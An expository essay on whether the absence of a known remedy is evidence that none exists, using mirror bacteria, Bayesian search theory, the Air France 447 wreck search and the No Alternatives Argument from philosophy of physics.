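# Is the Lack of a Known Solution Evidence That None Exists? Reasoning About Unsolved Global Risks

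## What "no known solution" can mean

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes in which every molecule would be the mirror image of its counterpart in natural life. Natural amino acids, the units of proteins, are almost exclusively left-handed and natural sugars are right-handed, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one. Evolution could not, because it would have to invert all of an organism's molecules at once, but a laboratory might. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains the concern. Immune systems evolved to deal with natural bacteria, as did the viruses and predators that feed on bacteria, and mirror bacteria might evade them all. Infection could then threaten people, animals and crops, while the bacteria colonised parts of the wider environment like an invasive species. Nobody has an adequate remedy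 for that outcome.

When people hear that a risk has no known solution, some conclude that the case is hopeless, and others that there is no need to worry because a remedy will turn up. How much evidence the lack of a known solution provides for either conclusion is a question for epistemology, the study of what people may reasonably believe and on what grounds. Whether researchers should publish a danger they discover but cannot avert also depends on the answer.

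A mitigation strategy is a course of action that would prevent a harm or make it acceptably unlikely or small. An open problem is a stated problem for which the relevant community knows no accepted solution. The everyday phrase "no known solution" is looser, and it causes much of the confusion because people use it for at least five different claims.

### Five claims behind one phrase

| What the speaker may mean | Grounds the claim needs | What would overturn it |
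|---|---|---|
| I know of no solution | The speaker's own word | Very little; it is a report about one person |
| The literature contains no solution | A thorough reading of the record | One overlooked reference |
| A serious search has failed | Evidence that capable people looked, and where | Signs that the search was casual or narrow |
| A solution exists, but people have not adopted it | A worked-out solution | A fatal flaw in it, or its adoption |
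| No solution is possible | A proof | An error in the proof, or an assumption that does not fit the case |

People can move from one row of this table to a lower one without noticing. This has happened even in mathematics, where problems have exact statements, so it can happen in less exact fields too. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that tracks the problems left behind by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős and marks many of them "open". On the page *Erdős Problem #164*, Bloom warns that the label reflects his current belief and that literature unknown to him may already settle the matter. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems that had been "open for decades". The Decoder reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", because "open" on his site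 meant that he personally did not know a solution. The model had found answers that other people had already published.

The next claim in the table, that the literature contains no solution, is harder to support than it looks. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, from early 2026, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed an "open" Erdős problem that seemed too easy and asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. He and a colleague, Mark Sellke, then found existing full solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper settled yet another, though the paper's author didn't realize it. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, supplied a problem for a test meant to contain only problems with no answer online, but a partial proof later surfaced in an archived copy of his own website.

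*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) counted 652 problems that the site still listed as open in August 2026. After most of a year of machine-assisted reading, that label deserves more trust than it did in 2025. People rarely search the literature this way for remedies to public hazards, so a remedy may lie in the literature of a field that those worried about the hazard never read.

The literature may also be empty because nobody has looked for a solution, which is different from a failed search, meaning one that has ended, or run so far, without finding a solution. Mirror bacteria are close to the first case. Scientists had talked informally about the danger for decades, WHO notes, but nobody assessed it thoroughly until building mirror life began to look possible. A group of 38 scientists published the first in-depth risk assessment in December 2024, so few people can have spent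 long looking for countermeasures.

The pessimism about treatment rests instead on chemistry and logistics. Most antibiotics depend on the handedness of their targets, so only a few would work on mirror bacteria: those whose own molecules have no handedness, or that come as a mixture of both forms. No vaccine exists, and WHO judges that protecting every species at risk would probably be impossible. These arguments would be just as strong if nobody had ever looked for a remedy, so a critic has to address the chemistry and logistics directly.

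Sometimes "no known solution" describes a hazard that has a familiar solution. The surest protection against mirror bacteria is not to create them, and scientists who published in 2024 recommended this unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. But there is no settled agreement on where to stop. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, which would make a mirror cell's proteins, while discussion of the other enabling technologies continues. We know how to avoid the catastrophe but not how to stop the bacteria once they are loose, so people who disagree about whether mirror life has a known solution may be answering different questions.

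An impossibility result is a proof that nothing can meet a stated set of requirements under stated assumptions. Only such a proof would permanently rule out a solution, and only where its assumptions hold. Nobody has offered one for mirror bacteria.

### Three things that may be lacking

A hazard may have no solution in principle, meaning that nothing would work even with unlimited time and perfect cooperation. Or a solution may exist, but people may be unable to find it and put it into effect before the harm occurs. Or people may have a solution in time but be unwilling to carry it out.

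All of these come up with mirror bacteria, at different points. For human patients, WHO thinks it should be possible to develop new drugs against mirror bacteria, and also conjugate vaccines, which attach a weak target to a carrier that the immune system notices. So a solution probably exists in principle, but it might not arrive in time. Somebody would have to develop these products, manufacture them at scale and distribute them around the world during an outbreak, and the bacteria might become resistant. Drug development also could not begin in time if nobody knew there was an outbreak. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, if a mirror organism escaped from a laboratory, nobody would have any way of knowing whether it would persist and spread, or whether anyone could detect it.

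Not creating the organism, by contrast, would work and is possible today. We would also give up little by refraining. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life and expects that chemical synthesis could supply the mirror molecules wanted for medicine. The only difficulty is whether everyone able to create the organism would refrain, including anyone who wanted to do harm.

An optimist is entitled to relax only if a single mitigation strategy, or a combination that works as one, passes all three tests. A vaccine that would arrive too late and a ban that some laboratories would ignore do not add up to a solution just because each passes the test the other fails. To justify concluding that no solution exists, a pessimist has to show that every strategy fails at least one test, including strategies nobody has thought of yet, and a list of the failures so far cannot show that.

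The deadline for finding a solution can also change. WHO cites an estimate that the capacity to create mirror life is at least a decade away and would need large investments. If funders withhold the money, researchers will have more years to find countermeasures, and a problem that was not solvable in time may become solvable in time even without new ideas. A rush to build the organism would leave them less time, so even a solution that works in principle might come too late.

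### The argument from ignorance

Logicians have a name for the reasoning behind both hasty conclusions. An argument from ignorance, in the modern textbook sense given by Lander University's *The Appeal to Ignorance*, infers that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. "Nobody has shown that a remedy exists, so there is none" has this form. So does "nobody has shown that a remedy is impossible, so there will be one." Set side by side, the two inferences discredit each other, because the same state of ignorance would support both. (The optimist may have a better argument, for instance from how often people solved such problems in the past. That is an argument from a record, and it needs the record.)

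The Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, comes from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* of 1690, but Locke used it for a debating tactic in which one party requires the other to "admit what they allege as a proof, or to assign a better". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* points out that Locke never called this a fallacy, and that the ignorance he had in mind is comparative, since the opponent may have evidence but none that is better. Locke objected that my failure to think of a better argument does not show that yours is right.

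Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, identifies the question "Have you got a better plan?" as a close everyday relative of Locke's version. The question can be fair in a practical discussion, since a committee that has to act tonight may reasonably take the best proposal it has. In a dispute about facts, though, it often shifts the burden of proof. Arguments about grave risks tend to combine Locke's version with the modern textbook one. Someone who says "tell me the solution, or admit that there isn't one" makes Locke's demand and then, if no one answers, concludes that no solution exists.

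Still, arguments of the modern form are sometimes sound. Hinton explains that they never work as strict deductions but can work as defeasible reasoning, which is reasonable to rely on until something new comes to light. One of his examples, borrowed from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, is a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence against a suspect. The investigators may conclude that the suspect is probably innocent because they have an extra premise: had he been guilty, an investigation like theirs would have found something. If an agent had merely glanced at a file, that premise would fail and the conclusion would lose its support. Lander University's *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam* similarly notes that in many respectable arguments of this form, some real evidence favours one side. The ignorance then results from an inquiry, and the strength of the argument depends on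 the quality of that inquiry.

The disagreement over Walton's second example matters more for catastrophic risks. He argued that if you do not know that a gun is unloaded, it is prudent to assume that it is loaded. Hinton agrees that you should act as if the gun is loaded, but denies that you are presuming it is. People at a firing range infer only that the gun might be loaded, and act accordingly. Similarly, it is sensible not to stake a fortune on black at roulette, but foolish to presume that black will lose, since its chances are almost even.

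Hinton seems right about this distinction. A government may reasonably plan as though no cure for mirror bacteria will arrive, because relying on a cure that never came would be so harmful. That plan isn't evidence that a cure is impossible, and a scientist can think a cure quite likely without contradicting it.

### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Investigations like the FBI's can be more or less thorough. Probability theory can account for these differences, as a small case shows.

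A man wonders whether his neighbour is away. She is away about one evening in five, so before he looks out he gives it a probability of 20 per cent. This starting figure is the prior. He then sees that her front window is dark. The window is always dark when she is away, but it is also dark on one in four of the evenings she is at home, because she has gone to bed early or is at the back of the house. Over 100 evenings, she is away on 20, all of them dark, and at home on 80, of which 20 are dark. That makes 40 dark evenings, and she is away on half of them, so he should now put the probability at 50 per cent. This revised figure is the posterior.

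The likelihood ratio measures what the dark window contributed. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival, here 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The prior odds that she is away are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

which gives 4 to 4, or even odds, the same 50 per cent as before. A ratio of 1 would have left his opinion where it was. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

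Suppose the neighbour nearly always sits at the back, so that the front window is dark on 72 of her 80 evenings at home. The likelihood ratio falls to 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, and the posterior is 20 out of 92, or about 22 per cent. The man has seen the same dark window but learned almost nothing from it. If the ratio is 4 again, but he began at 80 per cent because she had mentioned a trip, his posterior odds are 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on the strength of a piece of evidence and still reach very different conclusions, because they began with different probabilities.

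The neighbour is either at home or not, and the 20 per cent describes only the man's information. Similarly, a remedy either exists or does not, and the probability that it exists expresses how far the evidence supports that claim.

In this case, "no remedy exists" corresponds to "she is away", and "nobody knows of a remedy" corresponds to the dark window. If no remedy exists, nobody will know of one, just as the window is always dark when she is away. The likelihood ratio then depends on how likely it is that an existing remedy would still be unknown, which depends on how well people have searched. For mirror bacteria, that probability is high because the first in-depth assessment of the danger was less than two years ago, so the ratio cannot be far above 1.

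## When a failed search is evidence that nothing is there

If the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right, the ratio is exactly 1 however well people have searched. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, used the slogan in 2002 about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Applied to grave risks, it would mean that decades of failed attempts to find a remedy are no evidence about whether one exists.

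People rightly ignore the slogan in everyday life. A woman looks out of her window, sees no sign of rain and concludes that it is not raining. She has no evidence of a storm on Jupiter either, but she would be foolish to conclude that Jupiter is calm. Her conclusion about the rain rests on the same kind of extra premise as the FBI's conclusion about its suspect. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, sets out Walton's form of the argument, which here runs:

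- I have no evidence that it is raining.
- If it were raining, I would have evidence that it is.
- So it is not raining.

The same premise about Jupiter would be false, since she would have no evidence of a storm there even if there were one. The argument is a strict deduction if the premise is stated without exceptions, but the premise usually has exceptions. For example, drizzle can be too fine to see from indoors, and capable researchers can miss a remedy.

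The philosopher Elliott Sober therefore replaced the premise with a comparison of probabilities, using the law of likelihood, which says that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. In his main example, biologists look for fossils of a form intermediate between two living species to find out whether the species have a common ancestor. If they do, and evolution is gradual, intermediates must have existed. If the species arose separately, intermediates are less likely but still possible, because one species may once have looked more like the other.

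Some invented numbers illustrate the asymmetry that Sober found. Suppose intermediates certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, but had only a one in ten chance of existing if the species arose separately. Suppose also that a dig has a one in a hundred chance of finding a fossil of any intermediate that existed. The dig then succeeds with probability 0.01 under common ancestry and 0.001 under separate ancestry, so a find favours common ancestry by 10 to 1. It fails with probability 0.99 under common ancestry and 0.999 under separate ancestry, so a failure favours separate ancestry by a ratio of only about 1.01. The rarity of fossils reduces the chance of a find by the same factor under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the 10 to 1 ratio. But it also makes failure almost certain under both, which is why a failure is such weak evidence for separate ancestry.

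Sober concluded that the slogan is literally false, though often close to the truth, because a missing observation is often only very weak evidence. In the fossil example, it is weak because the dig was unlikely to turn up an intermediate even if one had existed. If the biologists had a 90 per cent chance of finding a fossil of any intermediate that existed, finding none would favour separate ancestry by about 9 to 1.

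Success and failure are even more unequal as evidence when the search is for a remedy, because finding one that works proves that a remedy exists.

### The probability that remains

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a solution exists. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found a solution if one existed. The search can fail in two ways. Either a solution exists and the searchers miss it, which has probability p(1−d), or no solution exists, which has probability 1−p. Added together these come to 1−pd, the total probability of failure. The probability that a solution exists after all is the share of that total in which the searchers missed it:

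posterior = p(1−d) / (1−pd)

If a search has probability d of finding a solution when one exists, its failure gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(1−d) in favour of "no solution". The ratio is 2 when d is 50 per cent and 20 when d is 95 per cent.

| Probability of a solution before the search | After failure, d = 0.05 | After failure, d = 0.5 | After failure, d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
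| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Someone who starts with a 0.8 probability that a solution exists has little reason to change it when a casual search fails. If the search would find half of all such solutions, its failure should lower that probability somewhat. If it would find nearly all of them, its failure should change the person's mind. "No solution" becomes the likelier answer only if d, the share of such solutions the search would find, is above 0.75. For someone who starts at 0.99, d has to be about 0.99, and few searches are that good.

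The left-hand column applies to mirror bacteria. If the work since the first risk assessment had a one in twenty chance of finding an adequate remedy, assuming one exists, then someone who initially thought it 80 per cent likely that a remedy exists should now think it 79 per cent likely.

The value of d also depends on what people are looking for. Ten years of hard work might find most of the remedies usable within a decade but miss nearly all of those that need a century of further science. Failure after those ten years would then be strong evidence that the problem can't be solved in time, but very weak evidence that it has no solution in principle.

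### Searches that nobody made

If nobody searches, d is zero and the formula returns p unchanged. Stephens makes the same point with bear tracks. Finding no tracks around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, but only for someone who went outside to look. A person who stayed in bed would have seen no tracks whether or not a bear came by. Likewise, if nobody has checked a drug for harmful side effects, the lack of reports is no evidence that it is safe.

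A search provides no evidence if it never took place or its results are not yet known. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a reply to Sober, Strevens (2008) sets aside a fossil expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the site and another that has not yet reported back. Similarly, a list of past failures to find a remedy should leave out research programmes that lost their funding before they tested anything.

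Stephens imagines a friend staying at the cabin who always covers up bear tracks. Clean snow would then be no evidence at all, however carefully one looked. If a company or an army had a remedy and kept it secret, its absence from the published literature would be equally uninformative.

### If success would be good news

Take the middle case again, with p at 0.8 and d at 0.5. Before the search starts, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will succeed and raise the probability of a solution to 1. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will fail and lower the probability to 0.67. Weighting each result by its chance gives

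0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.8

which is the starting figure. The weighted average always comes back to it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If people could expect a search to leave them more hopeful on average, they should already be more hopeful now. So anyone who would take a discovery as good news has to take the lack of one as at least slightly bad news. Strevens calls a close relative of this the "risk principle": an experiment that might confirm a hypothesis must also be capable of disconfirming it.

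A failed search may only slightly lower the probability that a solution exists. When d is 0.05, a search has a 4 per cent chance of raising that probability from 0.8 to 1, and a 96 per cent chance of lowering it by less than one percentage point. But small falls add up, and twenty failed independent searches of that quality would lower it from 0.8 to 0.59.

People do break the rule, sometimes with terrible results. Another Yudkowsky essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, takes an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage so far, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it to mean that they were waiting to strike together. Saboteurs might lie low for a while,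 but a quiet winter was still more likely if there were no saboteurs, so it was evidence against Warren's fear. He would surely have taken actual sabotage as confirmation too, so he had left no outcome that could count against that fear.

An optimist reasons in the same way if they treat a promising drug as proof that a cure is coming and a failed drug as a sign that scientists are getting closer. A failed search can produce a partial result that outweighs the failure, but then the optimist's evidence is the partial result, and they should be able to point to it. Likewise, a pessimist who said from the start that a team was too small to find anything cannot later offer that team's failure as strong evidence that there was nothing to find.

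### How far people can agree on the size

The direction of the evidence is settled, but its strength depends on d, and people may disagree about d. Strevens bases a rival reading of the slogan on this disagreement. He calls evidence objective to the degree that informed people agree on the likelihood ratio. If an expedition finds a fossil of an intermediate form, everyone agrees that the form existed, however small the chance of finding it was. If the expedition finds nothing, the ratio depends on how the animal lived, whether any specimen fossilised and whether the fossil lay where the team dug, and scientists will put different probabilities on all of these. They can agree that the failure counts against the form's existence but disagree about whether it probably never existed or they have not looked nearly hard enough.

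Strevens takes statisticians who use the slogan to mean that "absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence", and that science should officially admit only objective evidence. He does not claim to share this view. He points out that it implies a failed search, however long, is never scientific evidence that a thing does not exist, unless the search covered every place the thing could be. Strevens thinks the reasoning behind the view deserves serious attention but may "go a little too far".

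It probably does, because people can agree on a range without agreeing on a number. If every informed party accepts that d lies between 0.5 and 0.95, then anyone who started at 0.8 must end up between 0.17 and 0.67. That range is wide, but everyone who started at 0.8 must lower their estimate. Strevens says that objectivity comes in degrees, and this looks like a moderate degree.

His worry has more force when a hazard is new and nobody can put limits on d. One expert may think the search was almost worthless and another that it was nearly exhaustive. If both start with a probability of 0.8 that a remedy exists, the first ends at 0.79 and the second at 0.17. They would do better to argue about the search than about whether a remedy exists, because they disagree about the search and can examine its records.

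### Ten teams and one blind spot

People often argue that a search was thorough by counting the searchers. Suppose ten teams look for a solution, and each has a 0.2 chance of finding it if it exists. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, so the probability that at least one finds it is about 0.89. If the probability that a solution exists was 0.8 before the search, ten failures lower it to about 0.30.

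Now suppose that all ten teams learned the same methods and read the same papers, so that whatever one team misses, the others miss too. Their combined detection probability is still 0.2, the same as a single team's, and their ten failures lower the probability that a solution exists only from 0.8 to 0.76. An outsider who saw only a list of ten failures could not tell whether the teams had searched independently.

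Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Say there is an even chance that the solution, if there is one, lies in a field that none of the teams knows, where none of them could find it. Otherwise each team has a 0.4 chance, which keeps its overall chance at 0.2. All ten now miss an existing solution with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

and the probability that a solution exists falls from 0.8 to 0.67. It would stay at about 0.67 if another hundred teams of the same kind joined in and failed. The original ten have already searched the familiar ground so well that almost no probability remains there. What remains is split between the unfamiliar field, with about two thirds, and no solution at all, with about one third. A single team that knew the unfamiliar field, and had a 0.4 chance of finding a solution that lay there, would bring the figure down to 0.55 by failing.

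In arguments about grave risks, "the best minds have worked on this for years" is weaker evidence that no solution exists than it sounds if those people had the same training, because they may share blind spots. The evidence is stronger if they came from different disciplines, disagreed about the nature of the problem and tried approaches that the others thought misguided. Difficulty can also weaken the evidence from repeated failures, since a solution too hard for one team to find is probably too hard for similar teams.

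### The search for Air France 447

Search planners have to put numbers on this reasoning when they look for lost ships and aircraft. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, calculated that the wreck had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. Searches failed to find it, and in July 2010 the BEA asked analysts to map where it might be, taking every failed search into account. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they made the map in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*.

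The analysts began with a prior that combined three scenarios. The first, weighted 0.35, spread the probability evenly over the circle. The second, also weighted 0.35, was based on nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising altitude, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began. The third, weighted 0.3, came from tracing the bodies found on the surface back along the winds and currents to where they might have entered the water. The analysts drew 75,000 possible wreck positions from this mixture and gave them equal weight.

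For each failed search, the analysts multiplied the weight of every position by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. With only two possible places, one searched and one not, this gives the formula p(1−d)/(1−pd). Unlike people searching for a remedy, the analysts knew that the wreck was somewhere in the circle, so any probability taken from the searched places had to go to other places in the circle. When a search for a remedy fails, part of the probability goes to there being no remedy.

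| Failed search | The analysts' estimate of detection |
|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships looking for floating debris, first six days | Calculated for each position, but with a 0.7 chance that the search was ineffective for unknown reasons |
| Ships listening for the flight recorders' beacons, June and July 2009 | 0.77 within 1,730 metres of a ship's track |
| Sonar on the seabed, August 2009 | 0.9 inside the searched area |
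| Sonar on the seabed, April and May 2010 | 0.9 inside the searched areas |

The entry for floating debris is the most unusual. According to standard Coast Guard tables, the crews were unlikely to go almost six days without seeing anything, so the analysts assigned a probability of 0.7 to something unknown having gone wrong. This meant the failed surface search could never be strong evidence against any position. Even where the tables made detection certain, the likelihood ratio was only 1 divided by 0.7, or about 1.4. People who weigh failed searches for remedies could make the same allowance for unknown faults, though they would have to guess its size, as the analysts did.

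The aircraft carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that should have sent out a sound signal underwater, but the two beacons may not have failed independently. The analysts calculated that the listening equipment had at least a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon in range. They used 0.9 because they had learned from past searches that manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic about their equipment. Earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If a crash that destroyed one would also destroy the other, the chance was only 0.72. The analysts gave the dependent case three times the weight of the independent one, which produced the figure of 0.77.

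That number greatly affected the estimates for the places the ships had covered. If they had listened over a patch of seabed with a 10 per cent chance of holding the wreck, hearing nothing would cut that chance to about 2.5 per cent. But if both beacons were dead, the ships could not have heard them anywhere, so the chance would stay at 10 per cent. The analysts doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, assuming that neither had worked.

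The BEA published the study in January 2011. The next search began near the centre of the circle, and on 3 April, after about a week, the searchers found the wreck some 14,000 feet down. It lay in a high-probability part of the second map, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators later recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it made no sound. Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed. They also think they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of the wreck's position together, because hearing nothing at a likely spot is some evidence both that the wreck is elsewhere and that the beacons have failed.

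The prior could also be wrong. Before the 2010 sonar search, a group of oceanographers had used drift calculations to recommend a rectangle north and west of the last known position, which they described as a 95 per cent confidence zone. Suppose someone read that as a 95 per cent probability and gave the sonar a 0.9 chance of detecting the wreck if it was there. After the search failed, they should still have thought there was about a 66 per cent chance that the wreck was inside the rectangle. It was in fact outside. An overconfident prior can stay too high even after a very good search fails, and the same could happen to someone who began certain that a remedy must exist.

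The sonar estimates had better support than any estimate available for remedies. The crews detected objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, so they knew the equipment worked. Researchers could similarly test a method of finding remedies on already solved problems, but those problems are easier, since somebody managed to solve them.

Stone and colleagues believe that a Bayesian plan for the 2010 search could have saved up to a year. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, gives the technique less credit. He notes that the earlier searchers also had different information and beliefs, and that a Bayesian calculation accounts only for the uncertainties that people choose to include. If the analysts had assumed that the wreck could not be in an area already searched, the 2011 search would have missed it.

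## Telling a hard problem from an impossible one

Unlike the wreck of Flight 447, a remedy may not exist. If a search for one fails, there may be no remedy, or it may be too hard for the searchers to find, and the two cases look alike from the outside. Philosophers of physics have studied a similar ambiguity while debating whether scientists may trust a theory because nobody has proposed a rival to it.

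### The No Alternatives Argument

String theory is an attempt to describe all the forces of nature together. Physicists cannot test it, because its characteristic effects should appear only far beyond the reach of present experiments. Many of them trust it anyway, partly because long effort has produced no good alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether failure to find an alternative is evidence for a theory. It would be odd evidence, since string theory does not predict what physicists will manage to invent.

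Their answer goes by way of an unknown number, Y. This is how many rival theories fit the existing data, meet the same theoretical requirements and make different predictions about future experiments. If Y is small, scientists are less likely to find a rival, so a failure to find one suggests that Y is small. And if Y is small, the theory they already have is more likely to be right, because there were fewer wrong ones for them to hit on instead. ("Right" here means only that the theory agrees with all observations, past and future.)

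Another variable, D, stands for difficulty. It covers everything else that affects whether scientists find a rival: how hard the problem is, how clever they are, and what computers, experiments and mathematics they have to work with. The argument then needs five assumptions:

- Once we know how many rivals exist, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is right.
- The number of rivals is independent of the difficulty.
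- Extra rivals never make scientists less likely to find one, and extra difficulty never makes them more likely to.
- Extra rivals never make the existing theory more likely to be right.
- There are at least two numbers of rivals that we cannot rule out, and the smaller of them makes it strictly more likely both that scientists find no rival and that the theory is right.

The three philosophers prove from these assumptions that finding no rival always raises the probability that the theory is right. For each pair of possible values of Y, the proof multiplies the difference in the theory's chance of being right by the difference in the chance of finding no rival. A smaller Y never lowers either chance, so no product is negative, and the last assumption guarantees that at least one is positive. The result holds even if there may be infinitely many rivals, provided that one is not certain there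 are.

Suppose a theory is equally likely to have several rivals or none. It has a 0.8 chance of being right if it has none and a 0.2 chance if it has several, so its overall chance is 0.5. If there are several rivals, scientists who look for one have an even chance of finding it. When they find nothing, the probability that there are no rivals rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the probability that the theory is right rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

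Physicists have reasoned this way successfully at least once. From the 1980s they believed that only the Higgs mechanism could explain their data, though they considered many versions of it possible. They were therefore confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find a Higgs particle, and in 2012 it did.

### When failure means "too hard for us"

Failing to find a rival theory also makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Dawid and colleagues admit that the failure may support the claim that the problem is "too complicated for our current science" more strongly than it supports the theory. Anyone who relies on the argument in a real case therefore has to show that the failure supports the theory more strongly. Dawid and colleagues concede that this is hard to prove in general, because it depends on the probabilities people start with and on how they measure support.

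Remedies raise the same problem, but applying the argument to them means adapting it, since the original covers only theories. In the original, scientists already have one theory and look for others, whereas people facing a grave risk do not have even one remedy. Y now stands for the number of adequate remedies. The question is whether Y is zero, so the argument no longer needs the step from the number of rivals to the truth of a theory.

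Suppose the probability that a problem has no solution is 0.2, and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard for the people working on it. If a solution exists, they have a 0.9 chance of finding it when the problem is easy and a 0.1 chance when it is hard. A problem with no solution can still be "easy" in this sense, meaning that these people would probably have found a solution if one existed.

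| Case | Before the search | Chance that the search fails | Product | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solution exists, easy | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| A solution exists, hard | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| None exists, easy | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| None exists, hard | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The products add up to 0.6, the total probability of failure. The two cases with no solution contribute 0.2 to that total, so the probability that no solution exists rises from 0.2 to 0.33. The two hard cases contribute 0.46, so the probability that the problem is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

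Whether "none exists" or "hard" gained more from the failure depends on the measure. The probability of "hard" rose by more percentage points, 27 against 13. The probability of "none exists" grew by a larger factor, 1.67 against 1.53. If we compare odds instead, "hard" grew by the larger factor, 3.3 against 2. We don't have to choose a measure to decide what to do next, because after the failure the most likely case by far is that a solution exists and is hard to find.

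Further failures also add less evidence than independent failures would, because after the first one, any solution that exists is probably hard to find. If two independent searches each had a 0.5 chance of finding any solution that exists, the failure of both would raise the probability that none exists from 0.2 to 0.5. Here the average chance is also 0.5, but two failures raise that probability only to 0.38. Ten failures raise it to 0.59, whereas ten independent ones would raise it above 0.99.

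### Objections and replies

*A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg, 2014) proves a more general version of the theorem, which does not assume that the number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty. Independence is doubtful for remedies, because very strict requirements may leave few remedies or none, and may also make any that exist hard to find. Suppose that 30 per cent of hard problems and 10 per cent of easy ones have no solution, which keeps the average at 20 per cent. After a failed search, the probability that no solution exists is then 0.36, compared with 0.33 under independence, and the probability that the problem is hard is 0.83, compared with 0.77. These differences are small, and the general picture is the same.

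Another objection is that the effect may be too small to matter. The theorem guarantees only that the probability goes up, and Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that it cannot guarantee more than a negligible rise. In the example with even odds on several rivals or none, if the scientists have a 0.05 chance of finding a rival instead of 0.5, their failure raises the probability that the theory is right from 0.5 to 0.508. Menon argues that a substantial rise requires implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. Both could be right about different fields, and a new hazard with no record of successful research behind it looks more like Menon's case.

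Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, thinks the argument begs the question. Its defenders assume that a theory is less likely to be right if it has more rivals. An empiricist who believes that only observations within a theory's own domain can support it has no reason to accept this, since scientists do not pick theories at random.

He also offers a counterexample in which ten hypotheses have a probability of 0.1 each. Five of them imply some background claim, and the other five imply that it is false. If one of the five that imply the claim turns out to be impossible, the claim becomes less probable. Van Basshuysen argues that this should count against the four remaining hypotheses that imply it, so that each falls from 0.1 to about 0.099 even though a rival has been eliminated.

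The calculation seems to count the same evidence twice. Ordinary updating raises the probability of each of the nine remaining theories to 0.111, which already accounts for the background claim's fall from 0.5 to 0.44. (His final figures also add up to slightly more than 1.) His claim that the effect of losing a rival depends on the case is more convincing. If physicists reject a rival because of an assumption that the favoured theory shares, the favoured theory should lose support too.

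In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) in effect answers the empiricist. The data that support a tested theory would equally support any rival nobody has thought of that also fits them, so anyone who trusts the theory's next prediction already assumes there are few such rivals. This seems right. Even if it isn't, van Basshuysen's objection does not affect the version about remedies, which makes no claim about whether any theory is right.

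In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine theories that their successors went on to accept. He called these theories unconceived alternatives. Experts may likewise fail to think of a remedy that would work because of the limits of their own imagination, even if one exists.

Dawid accepts that the No Alternatives Argument cannot answer this worry on its own. Scientists may not have been "diligent or clever enough" to find an alternative, and an observer who thought so from the start will take their failure as further evidence of it. Dawid therefore looks at the field's record. If theories that also lacked known rivals have usually passed their tests, they probably had few rivals, because the scientists' lack of imagination cannot explain why the predictions came true. He allows that such a record may not carry over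 to string theory, which is much harder and less well understood than the theories in that record.

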